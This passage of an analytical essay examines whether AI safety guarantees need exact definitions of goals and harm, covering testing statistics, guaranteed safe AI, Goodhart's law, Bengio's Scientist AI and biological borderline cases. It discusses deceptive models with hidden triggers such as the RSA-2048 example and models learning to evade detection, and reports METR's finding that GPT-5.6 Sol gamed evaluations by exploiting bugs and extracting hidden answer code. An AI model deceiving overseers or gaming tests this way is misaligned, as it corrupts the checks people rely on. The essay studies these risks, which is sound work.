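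The two conditions describe what a definition of acceptability has to do and leave its content open. Hubinger suggests that it might include not deceiving people, or not resisting correction. Someone still has to define deception, which may be hard without some idea of what the system believes and is trying to achieve. But a developer could set some useful rules without any such idea, such as a ban on sending data outside a particular network.

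### What testing can show

A developer could try to establish acceptability by testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence reject any value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand trials without a failure show that the failure rate is below about three in a thousand. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million.

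Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without a test driver intervening. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. The test supports this only weakly, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still pass 37% of the time. They also point out that the result holds only under the same conditions. If other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars as they get used to them, the test will no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

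Developers also have to consider how often people will use the system. Hubinger uses a simple model in which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing, and trials in training and use come from the same distribution. After n clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next m uses is m/(n + m + 1). After three million clean trials, a system has about a 1% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 uses, a 50% chance in three million, and a 99% chance in 300 million. So testing protects a developer only if the system acts far less often in use than in tests, or if people can survive a few failures. Hubinger finds the odds improve considerably if it takes several failures to cause serious harm.

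More trials don't help if the system behaves differently when it is in use. Hubinger borrows an example from Christiano, in which a deceptive model misbehaves only when its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had publicly factored. Testers can't write that input without factoring the number, but the model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, and might see the right ones after somebody publishes them. A model could also start misbehaving on a certain date. Three million clean trials would be no evidence against either behavior, since none of them included the trigger.

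An obvious response is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make the model fail and train it on them. Christiano worries that the search may become steadily harder. If the Nth failure turns up only after 2ᴺ seconds, developers find sixteen failures in a day and only twenty-four in a year. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research group FAR.AI, gives a reason to take this worry seriously. Attackers had found serious weaknesses even in systems like AlphaZero, which play board games at a superhuman level, and FAR.AI suggests that worst-case robustness may continue to lag behind average performance.

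Christiano and Hubinger propose relaxing the search so that the adversary only has to describe a dangerous input, for example as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", without producing one. An overseer would then estimate how likely such inputs are to come up and how likely the model is to misbehave on them. The adversary would not need to know the factors, but the overseer must still predict what the model would do with an input that nobody can produce. Hubinger expects this to depend heavily on tools for examining the model's internals.

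### When is caution enough?

Buck Shlegeris argues in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that researchers often confuse the quite different reasons people may have for assuming the worst about AI systems. Only one of the reasons he discusses clearly calls for a guarantee.

That reason is the presence of an adversary. Suppose one in a million of the actions open to a system would be disastrous. A system picking actions at random would take about a million of them to reach a disaster, but a misaligned system looking for a disastrous action may need only one. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking its proposals for hidden traps, and expects the system to find one they miss. Blocking most of the dangerous options achieves little, because the system will use those that remain. Its overseers need a strong argument that no dangerous option is left, or that the system can't find any that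 are.

Some researchers argue that most of the models that training could produce would be misaligned. Shlegeris replies that this is a claim about proportions, because training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model. If half of the models it might find are aligned, the developer has a 50% chance of getting one. A training method that makes misaligned models rarer is therefore progress, even if some remain possible. The developer doesn't have to guard against every misaligned system that could exist, though they would have to guard against every strategy of one that already does.

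The precedent from biology therefore applies better to training AI systems than to containing a hostile one. Researchers can use rough criteria and imperfect statistics to study which training methods produce fewer bad models, much as breeders study which crosses produce fewer sick animals. This comparison assumes that researchers can recognize a bad model.

His other reasons support caution, or a choice of what to work on. Many individually unlikely things could go wrong, such as a terrorist joining the team that labels training data. If there were a hundred such dangers, each with an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one occurring would be 63%. That is a good reason to address as many as possible, but addressing each one helps even without a proof that the list is complete. Ryan Greenblatt, another alignment researcher, adds that people tend to be too optimistic about their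 plans, which is also a reason for wider safety margins.

Shlegeris also describes researchers who choose to work on scenarios worse than they expect. Some may think their work matters most where success and failure are about equally likely. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% would then concentrate on unusually bad scenarios, and someone who puts it at 95% would concentrate on unusually good ones. Others assume the worst because a solution that works there will also work in easier cases, as cryptographers do when they assume that someone intercepts every message.

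Christiano's own research belongs with this last group. In *My research methodology*, he describes proposing a method for training an aligned system, then looking for any plausible story in which the method produces a model that deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he rejects the proposal. He thought there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method for which nobody could come up with such a story. He expects the case for safety to rest on convincing arguments and years of failed attempts to break them, not on a literal proof.

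He also concedes that his problem is "incredibly imprecise", since he hasn't defined what counts as a plausible story or said which assumptions about the world a method may use. He doubts that progress requires full precision, though he suspects that a precise problem lies behind the vague one. So worst-case research can begin without exact definitions, but it needs them before it can produce a guarantee, because anyone relying on the guarantee has to know which cases it covers and what it rules out.

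### What a guarantee has to define

Some biologists do have to meet worst-case standards. Manufacturers of surgical implants commonly aim for no more than a one-in-a-million chance that an implant carries a living microbe. They measure how fast steam kills especially hardy bacterial spores and extrapolate, rather than culturing millions of implants. If steam kills 90% of the spores every two minutes, a million spores will fall to an average of one after 12 minutes and a millionth of one after 24. At that point, the chance that any survive is about one in a million.

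The calculation requires a model of how spores die and a criterion for death, which is that a spore no longer grows when given nutrients. It doesn't require a definition of life, and a better definition wouldn't have prevented the method's best-known gap. Prions, the misfolded proteins that cause Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, can survive steam treatment that kills every spore. They have no genes and few biologists would call them alive, but they can kill patients, so hospitals needed to guard against them too.

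The proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, which they call guaranteed safe AI, would replace testing with a model in a similar way. It has three parts:

- A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure that others can inspect.

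For a self-driving car, the world model would cover the vehicle, the road, the weather and the behavior of other drivers. The specification might limit the probability of a collision. The verifier would try to show that the car stays within that limit in every situation the model allows. If it succeeds, the result holds regardless of how the car's software works internally. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the AI system may remain uninterpretable.

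None of the three parts requires a definition of a goal. The specification requires a definition of harm, or at least of the harms that matter in the setting. Engineers already write narrow specifications of this kind for robots that must avoid collisions and for medical software. Dalrymple and colleagues think that similar methods could produce a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens.

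Harm is much harder to define for a general-purpose system. Dalrymple and colleagues ask what it would take to ensure that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm may depend on many facts about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be very detailed. People also disagree about whether certain outcomes are harmful. A simpler stand-in, such as a list of forbidden topics, would run into Goodhart's law once a capable system searched for ways around it.

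Developers could try partial remedies, such as using several specifications at once, letting a system learn from data what people mean by harm, or writing a rule that is stricter than necessary. For example, a rule that a medical robot may never enter an operating room would prevent some harmless visits as well as harmful ones, but developers could write it without defining harm. Biologists similarly handle an unidentified microbe as if it were dangerous.

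A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful. The world model then matters less, but someone has to find out what the chatbot believes, which Dalrymple and colleagues regard as difficult for systems whose internal workings are opaque. Concepts close to "goal" return here, because the developer is trying to guarantee something about the chatbot's reasons as well as its effects.

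### A guarantee about goals

A developer might go further and try to prove that a system has no harmful goals. The proof would have to rule out every harmful goal, so the developer would need an exact account of what goals are possible, which ones are harmful, and what it takes to pursue one. A low score on MacDermott and colleagues' measure wouldn't be enough, because it covers only the goals and situations that someone thought to test.

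A guarantee about a system's goals is attractive because it might hold in situations nobody had modeled. A proof about a car's collisions no longer applies if the car leaves the roads in its world model. If a developer could show that a system cares about people's safety and would keep caring about it anywhere, people might reasonably trust the system somewhere new. This is the best argument that needing guarantees means needing a definition of goals, and it is strongest for systems that act freely in a world too complicated to model.

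Even then, a guarantee about goals wouldn't be enough to ensure safety. A household robot that is trying to help may still give someone the wrong medicine. Its developer would need a separate argument that it is competent, and that argument would again need some standard of harm.

Dalrymple now describes his approach without referring to the AI system's goals. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview, he says the aim was never to prove an AI system safe. He compares the system to uranium, which is dangerous on its own but useful inside a reactor. People would keep the AI in a secure container, have it design something, and check a proof that the design meets their specification before releasing the design.

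A hostile system might hide something harmful in a design that meets the specification. To prevent this, Dalrymple would add tiebreakers until only one answer was possible. A request for a face mask might rank designs by cost, weight and efficiency, then by some fifty further criteria, such as having the smoothest possible shape. The system would have to prove that its answer was the unique best one. It could still refuse to answer, but it could not choose a harmful answer over a harmless one. He estimates that tasks with specifications of this kind account for 5–12% of GDP. For the rest of the economy, people would have to either trust a system without this protection or not use one.

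### Can anyone provide such guarantees?

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the approach will do what its supporters hope. He maintains a widely used program for testing software and isn't opposed to verification in general. He objects that even a small modern model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle, and that after proving something about a world model, someone must still show that the model matches the world. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

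Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that DNA synthesizers should have to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. The objection is much less damaging to a machine that only has to refuse certain known pathogens, because it needs a list and a reliable way to compare sequences rather than a theory of everything DNA can do to a person. Narrow guarantees like this are feasible partly because they replace the concept of harm with a criterion that a machine can check, but a new pathogen that isn't on the list will get through.

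Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's coauthors, replies to these and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that every proof is about a model, but argues that the model must be correct but doesn't have to be exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting the temperature itself. Engineers can also monitor a system in use and switch to a simpler backup when events don't match the model.

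Another critic, Andrew Dickson, had pointed out that engineers verified the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but had no proof that the landing would succeed. He argued that supporters of guaranteed safe AI were promising failure rates of zero in the physical world. Ammann answers that a guarantee can be a bound, such as a chance of at most 1% that a component overheats. This is a fair answer, but it changes what a guarantee offers, since a 1% bound may be excellent for an overheating component but useless for a catastrophe.

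Possible errors in the world model also limit how long a guarantee can last. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a proof that a system is safe for n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that it will be safe in reality. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, that is 99% for a hundred steps but only 37% for ten thousand. Ammann accepts that how far ahead anyone can verify a system is an open question, and suggests renewing guarantees at short intervals.

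Some combinations of guarantees may be impossible in principle. In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and artificial general intelligence if it always matches or exceeds human capability. They prove that no system can have all three properties. The definitions are very strict, and a system that occasionally makes a false claim could still be safe enough for most purposes. Avoiding false claims is also different from avoiding harm, so the result doesn't rule out the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose.

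### The state of the work in 2025 and 2026

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, but notes that suitable world models remain hard to construct. It also explains why some tasks are easier to verify than others. A physicist who discovers how to steer a rocket can usually write the method down as a program, but can't write down how they recognize their mother's face. Engineers may be able to extract a trained system's knowledge of rockets and verify it as ordinary code. Its ability to recognize faces would probably have to stay in a form that is much harder to check.

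The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program set up by Dalrymple and funded by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained why the program had dropped a plan to pay for specialized AI systems to write the necessary proofs. General models were improving so fast that he expected them to acquire many of the required abilities anyway. The program would instead build better tools for these models, and perhaps demonstrate the tools on a formally verified firewall.

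Ammann, who now directs the program, reports in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved from training AI systems to these tools. The original thesis also expressed hope for an international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now considers a timely agreement less likely, and the program has turned first to cybersecurity. This is a sensible place to start because software's behavior is easier to specify than the effects of advice or a new molecule, but success there would still be far from a guarantee about an AI system acting freely in the world.

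Dalrymple still thinks the original plan is technically feasible. He estimated in 2022 that it would take five to ten years, and told The Cognitive Revolution that this is now too late for it to be the main defense against dangerous AI. He hopes instead that many well-behaved AI systems will use the tools to prove things to one another and cooperate against hostile ones. His confidence that such systems will exist comes largely from asking successive models philosophical questions and judging their answers. He admits he can't pass this evidence on to others, which makes it weaker than even an average-case assurance.

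## Can AI systems be pushed into the borderline cases of a definition?

An average-case assurance holds only if later cases resemble the tested ones, and selection can make them differ. If developers try many AI systems and keep those that meet some criterion, the ones they keep may meet it in unusual ways. Critics of the biological precedent argue that this makes a rough definition of goals more dangerous than a rough definition of species. The interbreeding criterion fails for whiptail lizards, but that doesn't make the lizards more common.

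### How selection finds a test's mistakes

Suppose developers want a system that performs well and has no hidden goal. One in a hundred candidates has a hidden goal, and the developers' test misses 1% of those but never rejects a candidate without one. If they train a single candidate and it passes, the chance that it has a hidden goal is about one in ten thousand.

Now suppose the developers train many candidates and keep the best performer among those that pass. Suppose also that having a hidden goal makes any candidate outperform every candidate without one. The developers will then choose a system with a hidden goal whenever the test misses at least one. With n candidates, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which is 1% for a hundred candidates, 63% for ten thousand and 99% for fifty thousand. The chance rises even though the test is as accurate as before, because choosing the best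 performer favours the candidates that the test wrongly passed.

This result depends on the hidden goal being an advantage. If it made no difference to performance, the chance would stay at about one in ten thousand however many candidates the developers tried. Critics therefore have to explain why training or developers would favor the property that a definition is meant to exclude. They can plausibly do this for goals in general, because a system that steers persistently toward outcomes will finish tasks that other systems abandon, but it is less obvious why a harmful goal would help.

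A single training run has an effect similar to training fifty thousand separate language models, because it adjusts the system a very large number of times, each time toward whatever scored better.

### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe the general situation. Someone cares about a quantity G but can observe only a measure M, so they keep every option for which M is at least some threshold c. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimization can break the relationship between M and G:

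- In regressional failure, choosing options with a high M also means choosing lucky errors, so G turns out lower than M suggested.
- In extremal failure, selection reaches options so unusual that the old relationship between M and G no longer holds, as when the wind is stronger than a gauge can measure.
- In causal failure, the person's own intervention breaks the relationship, as when a teacher raises grades without teaching anything.
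- In adversarial failure, someone with different goals exploits the measure, as when people supposedly bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

Regressional failure is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but it usually does little damage. Suppose M is G plus random noise, and both G and the noise follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread. Options with an M of 4 then have an average G of 2, which is half of what the measure suggested but still much better than an option picked at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes this kind of failure as the easiest to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between M and G changes sharply in a region that nobody has observed.

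Optimizing an imperfect measure doesn't always backfire. In *Constructing Goodhart*, Wentworth found it surprisingly difficult to come up with a simple model in which aiming at an almost correct target does worse than not optimizing at all. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps are between the measure and the goal. When the distribution of gaps has a long tail, so that huge ones are not especially rare, further optimization can become useless or even harmful.

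### Slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong somewhere

Wentworth uses a short proof to answer people who say that every measure is imperfect. Let u(x) be the true value of an option x and m(x) its measured value, and suppose the two never differ by more than ε. Let a be the option with the highest true value and b the one with the highest measured value. Then

u(b) ≥ m(b) − ε ≥ m(a) − ε ≥ u(a) − 2ε.

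The first and last steps hold because the measure is never off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because b has the highest measured value. So someone who chooses b loses at most 2ε, however many options they search through.

For example, let ε be 1. Plan A is worth 10 but measures 9.1, and plan B is worth 8.2 but measures 9.2. Someone who trusts the measure will choose B and lose 1.8.

By contrast, another measure might be exactly right for 999 plans, each worth between 0 and 10, but give a value of 11 to a thousandth plan worth −100. Its average error over all the plans is only 0.11, compared with 0.95 for the two plans above. Someone who picks a plan at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the disastrous one, but someone who picks the plan with the highest measured value will always get it.

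The main danger is therefore a measure that fails badly somewhere, and a slightly vague measure can be safe even under strong optimization. This supports applying the biological precedent to AI, because a concept with fuzzy edges does little harm if the cases near the edge differ little in the ways that matter. But the proof requires the measure to be close to the true value for every option, including those nobody has examined, and good results on ordinary cases can't establish that.

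*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that every fully general test for dangerous AI systems sometimes fails badly. If a procedure can examine any agent and always finishes with the answer "safe" or "unsafe", someone could build an agent that runs the procedure on itself, then behaves harmlessly if the answer is "unsafe" and harmfully if it is "safe". The procedure will be wrong about that agent in every situation.

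Developers could avoid the problem by allowing the test to return "don't know" and discarding any system that gets this result. *Pandora's Toolbox* objects that working out which agents a test can handle is essentially the same problem again. That objection seems too strong. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, but programmers can use a language in which every loop runs a fixed number of times, and it is easy to check that a program follows this rule. The rule also excludes many programs that would stop. Nobody has found a comparable rule for safe AI systems that still permits the systems people want to build.

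### Designing a system that isn't an agent

Some developers choose to work on borderline cases of a concept. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build an AI system that is highly intelligent but not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the proposal as Scientist AI, and Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is now developing it. LawZero holds that agency depends on three things that come in degrees: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to a system). It wants to limit goal-directedness and affordances while increasing intelligence. If agency comes in degrees, it isn't clear how little of it a system must have to count as non-agentic.

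*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account. Its system centers on a Predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true given a fixed body of evidence. Before training, a separate process turns most of the text into records of who claimed what, so the Predictor has to explain why people say things rather than simply learn to talk like them. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens when people act on its predictions.

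They call this last property consequence-invariance. A predictor has it if swapping future outcomes throughout a question doesn't change its answers, as long as those outcomes are equally likely given the past, like heads and tails before a coin toss.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that moves one step left or right along a number line. The predictor announces a probability that the counter will move right, and the counter then moves right with that probability, as long as it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. The predictor can therefore influence the counter through its own forecasts. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so a consequence-invariant predictor must satisfy

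Q(right at z) = 1 − Q(right at −z),

where Q is the announced probability and z is the counter's position.

A predictor that steered the counter toward 5 would announce 0.75 at every position below 5, including 3 and −3. This breaks the rule, which requires 0.25 at one of those two positions if the probability at the other is 0.75. But a predictor that steered the counter toward zero would satisfy the rule, because it would announce 0.25 at 3 and 0.75 at −3. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. In a variant where the line is a closed loop and the counter starts from a random position, no position is special, and a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer toward any of them.

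A system that returns the counter to zero from any starting value has a goal in the rough sense that it steers toward an outcome across varied circumstances, so a consequence-invariant system can still have goals. Bengio and colleagues require only that the training process not favor one future over its mirror image, which they concede is difficult to check from a system's behavior. They don't require the trained Predictor itself to be consequence-invariant, since an imperfect predictor will make lopsided errors.

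The central theorem of their safety case doesn't mention agency or goals at all. People first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail, which is ordinary code outside the Predictor, withholds any answer that the Predictor estimates would make the event too much more likely. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind this guardrail still raises the odds of the event beyond a fixed limit, compared with giving no answers. The theorem is

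P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training scores, before training begins. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the limit is 1, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

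C measures how strongly training selects for danger. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because a dangerous Predictor gets no reward for the harm it causes. The reasoning is the same as in the hidden-goals example, where selection had no effect if the goals gave no advantage.

Nobody can calculate C or R in practice, so the safety case rests on arguments that both are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot and would have to misjudge 10,000 risky replies to cause a large disaster. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption.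 A single tendency to underrate slow, cumulative harm could produce all 10,000 errors, and the share of Predictors with that tendency might be closer to one in a hundred. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a systematic error would be dangerous and argue that it should be rare.

They also concede that a definition of harm that could withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem on its own. They think their definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not training. Instead of looking for Wentworth's True Names, developers can sometimes keep an imperfect definition away from the pressure that would break it.

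That protection may not last once someone builds an agent around the Predictor. In the setup *AI Safety* (2026) describes, an outside program receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch, and the Predictor forecasts their consequences. The whole system is an agent even if the Predictor isn't. If the outside program keeps proposing actions until the guardrail accepts one, it is searching for the guardrail's mistakes.

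Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that the same mathematics can produce an agent with this kind of guarantee, but the published safety case doesn't cover such agents. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) also states that the case excludes deliberate misuse and depends on assumptions. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique, predicts that the system will run into the same alignment failures as agents.

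For this safety case, "non-agentic" means that training doesn't reward a system for the effects of its answers. This is a claim about how people build the system, and they can make it without deciding what a goal is. But they also need a good account of harm and a reason to think that the Predictor's errors won't be correlated.

### When training selects for the border

Training can push a system to the edge of a definition even if nobody intends it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness gives a mouse a score that depends on how reliably it goes to the cheese. Suppose a developer rewards simulated mice for getting cheese but rejects any mouse that scores above 0.1 nats. The most successful mouse the developer can accept goes to the cheese about 72% of the time. If the developer lowers the limit to 0.05 nats, the figure falls to about 66%. Training will produce mice close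 to the limit wherever it is set, however exact the definition is.

This crowding does little harm, since a mouse just under the limit is hardly different from one just over it. The danger comes from cases where the measure is badly wrong. Suppose a company rewards an AI assistant for keeping customers subscribed, and rejects any assistant that scores highly for any goal on a list of harmful ones, such as deceiving customers. Training may then favor an assistant that makes customers feel guilty about leaving. If that goal isn't on the list, the assistant could score low for every listed goal while being very effective at making customers feel guilty. A longer list might help, but a sharper boundary between having a goal and not having one wouldn't, because this assistant clearly has the goal.

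Causal failures can also arise in training. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Training then makes answers longer without making them better.

A test for misbehavior can have the same problem. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, warns that if future models misbehave much less often, they may have learned to evade detection. One precaution is to keep some sources of evidence out of training. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning, because such training could encourage them to conceal their intentions. Biologists didn't need to protect their criteria in this way when the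 organisms weren't changing in response to them.

### Would a system search for flaws in its own values?

A system might also look for the gaps itself. In 2023, a contributor to an alignment forum asked why safety properties should have to withstand an adversary. A chatbot has to cope with users who try to trick it, but it is less clear who the adversary would be when a system works on its own. The contributor argued that if the system is trying to break its own safety properties, its developers have already made a serious mistake.

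Several people answered that planning is enough to create the problem. In many designs, one part of a system assigns values to possible outcomes, and another part searches for the plan with the highest value. If the first part wrongly gives a bad plan a very high value, the search will tend to find that plan, even if the system isn't hostile. One commenter compared this to a fantasy game in which players discover that the rules let them make an enormous explosion from bread, garlic and a cheap healing potion. The players ruin the battles planned by the person who wrote the rules, even though they have nothing against that person.

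The alignment researcher Quintin Pope thought this demanded too much. He argued that people's values would not withstand every attempt to subvert them, but that people mostly get by because they don't go looking for whatever would most mislead their judgment. He asked readers to imagine a book that a genie had optimized to convince them it contained the solution to alignment. Being convinced by it would be poor evidence that the solution worked, and someone who understood this could discount it. Pope pointed out that although users could trick ChatGPT into misbehaving, it did not steer conversations toward the tricks that worked on it, so the tricks mostly didn't affect anyone else.

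Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a related argument in 2022. They described a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version, the boy comes to care about working hard, while in the other he cares only about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work. The two boys behave alike at first, but as the second gets smarter, he finds more and more ways to win approval without working. The first has no reason to look for these tricks, because a plan that involves no work doesn't appeal to him.

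Like the critics, Turner and Baker doubt that anyone can write a grading rule that would withstand a superintelligent search for its flaws, even for a task as simple as petting dogs. But they conclude that developers should avoid building systems that aim for the highest grade. On this view, that design creates the need for a perfect definition.

The argument is persuasive for a system that considers only a few plans, but a wider search weakens it. A boy who cares about hard work still has to recognize it, and he will sometimes be mistaken. Suppose all the plans he considers are equally good, and his errors in judging them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, he will overrate the best-looking of three plans by 0.85 and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9, a small increase for so many more plans. But if his judgment occasionally fails by a huge amount, as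 the measure did for the thousandth plan, a search through a million plans will probably find one of those failures, and he could choose that plan without any wish to cheat.

A sensible system might limit its search for this reason, as Pope says people do. But it would need fairly good values to begin with, and developers would need some reason to believe that training had produced them. The argument does not apply to the kind of system Shlegeris worries about, which is already misaligned and looking for gaps in other people's checks.

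### How good is GPT-5.6 Sol?

In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models it studied as too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but called it plausible that later models would be able to. In June 2026, METR reported that it could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, because of cheating.

METR was trying to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it can complete about half the time. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

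The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a long task. It succeeds honestly in two, fails honestly in three and cheats in five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR discards those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The task is therefore beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first two rules and within it under the third.

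The choice also affects how the model compares with others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Discarding the attempts left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

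A model whose goal was to complete each task as intended would have had little reason to exploit a bug. GPT-5.6 Sol often behaved more like the boy who wants approval, so developers can't assume that current training produces systems like the other boy. But the results don't show that the model searches for flaws in its own values, since the rules it broke were METR's. METR also believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may be due to the tests as well as the model. Such cheating will matter more if systems have learned the criteria that people use to judge them.

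A sharper definition of cheating might have helped with attempts where the instructions left it unclear which strategies were allowed. But METR got its three estimates by applying different scoring rules to attempts it had already identified as cheating, and even with a perfect definition it would still have had to choose among those rules. A better definition also wouldn't have revealed any cheating that METR failed to detect.

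METR had no evidence of how well the model would have done without cheating. To get it, evaluators would have to fix the bugs, clarify the rules and rerun the tasks. In the meantime, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark results from OpenAI. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. Zoologists likewise fall back on other evidence for whiptail lizards.

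## Does biology face borderline cases made on purpose?

Biologists and breeders, like AI developers, can deliberately make things that sit at the edge of a category, and some do so because of what the category means in law. Critics of the biological precedent contrast AI with natural cases such as whiptail lizards, which did not evolve in order to escape the interbreeding criterion. They argue that a developer or a training process can put an AI system exactly where a definition fails.

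### Borderline cases in nature

A virus carries genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism and can reproduce only inside a host's cell. Most introductory textbooks state flatly that viruses are not alive. *The problem of defining life* (Abbott and Persson, 2026) reports an informal survey of 40 biologists at Lund University, who split almost evenly on the question.

In a 2025 preprint, Harada and colleagues described a microbe they named *Sukunaarchaeum*, which they found living with a species of plankton. Its genome is about 238,000 letters long, less than half the length of the smallest genome previously known in its domain, the archaea. Most of the genes they could identify are for copying DNA and making proteins. The microbe seems to have almost no metabolism of its own, so it presumably depends on its host for nearly everything, as a virus does. Unlike a virus, it has genes for its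 own ribosomes, which build proteins.

Natural selection can produce such an organism in small steps. A parasite that gets a nutrient from its host loses nothing when a mutation destroys the gene for making that nutrient, and it may save some energy. Over many generations, its descendants can lose most of what textbooks list as signs of life. Definitions of life play no part in this process, because an organism such as a virus gains no advantage when biologists classify it as nonliving. Biologists can therefore expect borderline cases without expecting evolution to favor the ones their definitions handle worst.

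### An embryo designed not to be one

Some people have designed a borderline case to fall outside a definition. Researchers usually obtain embryonic stem cells by destroying an embryo a few days old, and since 1996 the US Congress has barred federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. Under the law, any organism that comes from human eggs, sperm or body cells by fertilization, cloning or other means counts as an embryo. In 2004 William Hurlbut, a Stanford physician who sat on the President's Council on Bioethics, proposed making something that would yield stem cells without being an organism.

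Hurlbut called his method altered nuclear transfer. In ordinary cloning, a researcher replaces an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell, and the egg starts to develop as an embryo. Hurlbut proposed first switching off a gene in the new nucleus. One candidate was CDX2, which an embryo needs to form its trophoblast, the outer layer that helps build the placenta. The altered egg would still divide and produce stem cells, but it could not develop as an organized whole. Hurlbut compared the product to a teratoma, a tumor that can contain hair and teeth but that nobody considers an organism. If people accepted the comparison, scientists might get federal money, and opponents of embryo research would have a source of stem cells they could support.

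Critics replied that the product would be a damaged embryo. The biologists Douglas Melton and George Daley, writing with Charles Jennings, pointed out in 2004 that an embryo without CDX2 develops normally until it needs the gene, some days after it starts to grow. They saw no reason to think an embryo acquires moral status at that moment. Hurlbut answered that the defect would be present from the start, so no embryo would ever have existed. But some embryos from ordinary fertilization also carry fatal mutations from the start, and people still call them embryos.

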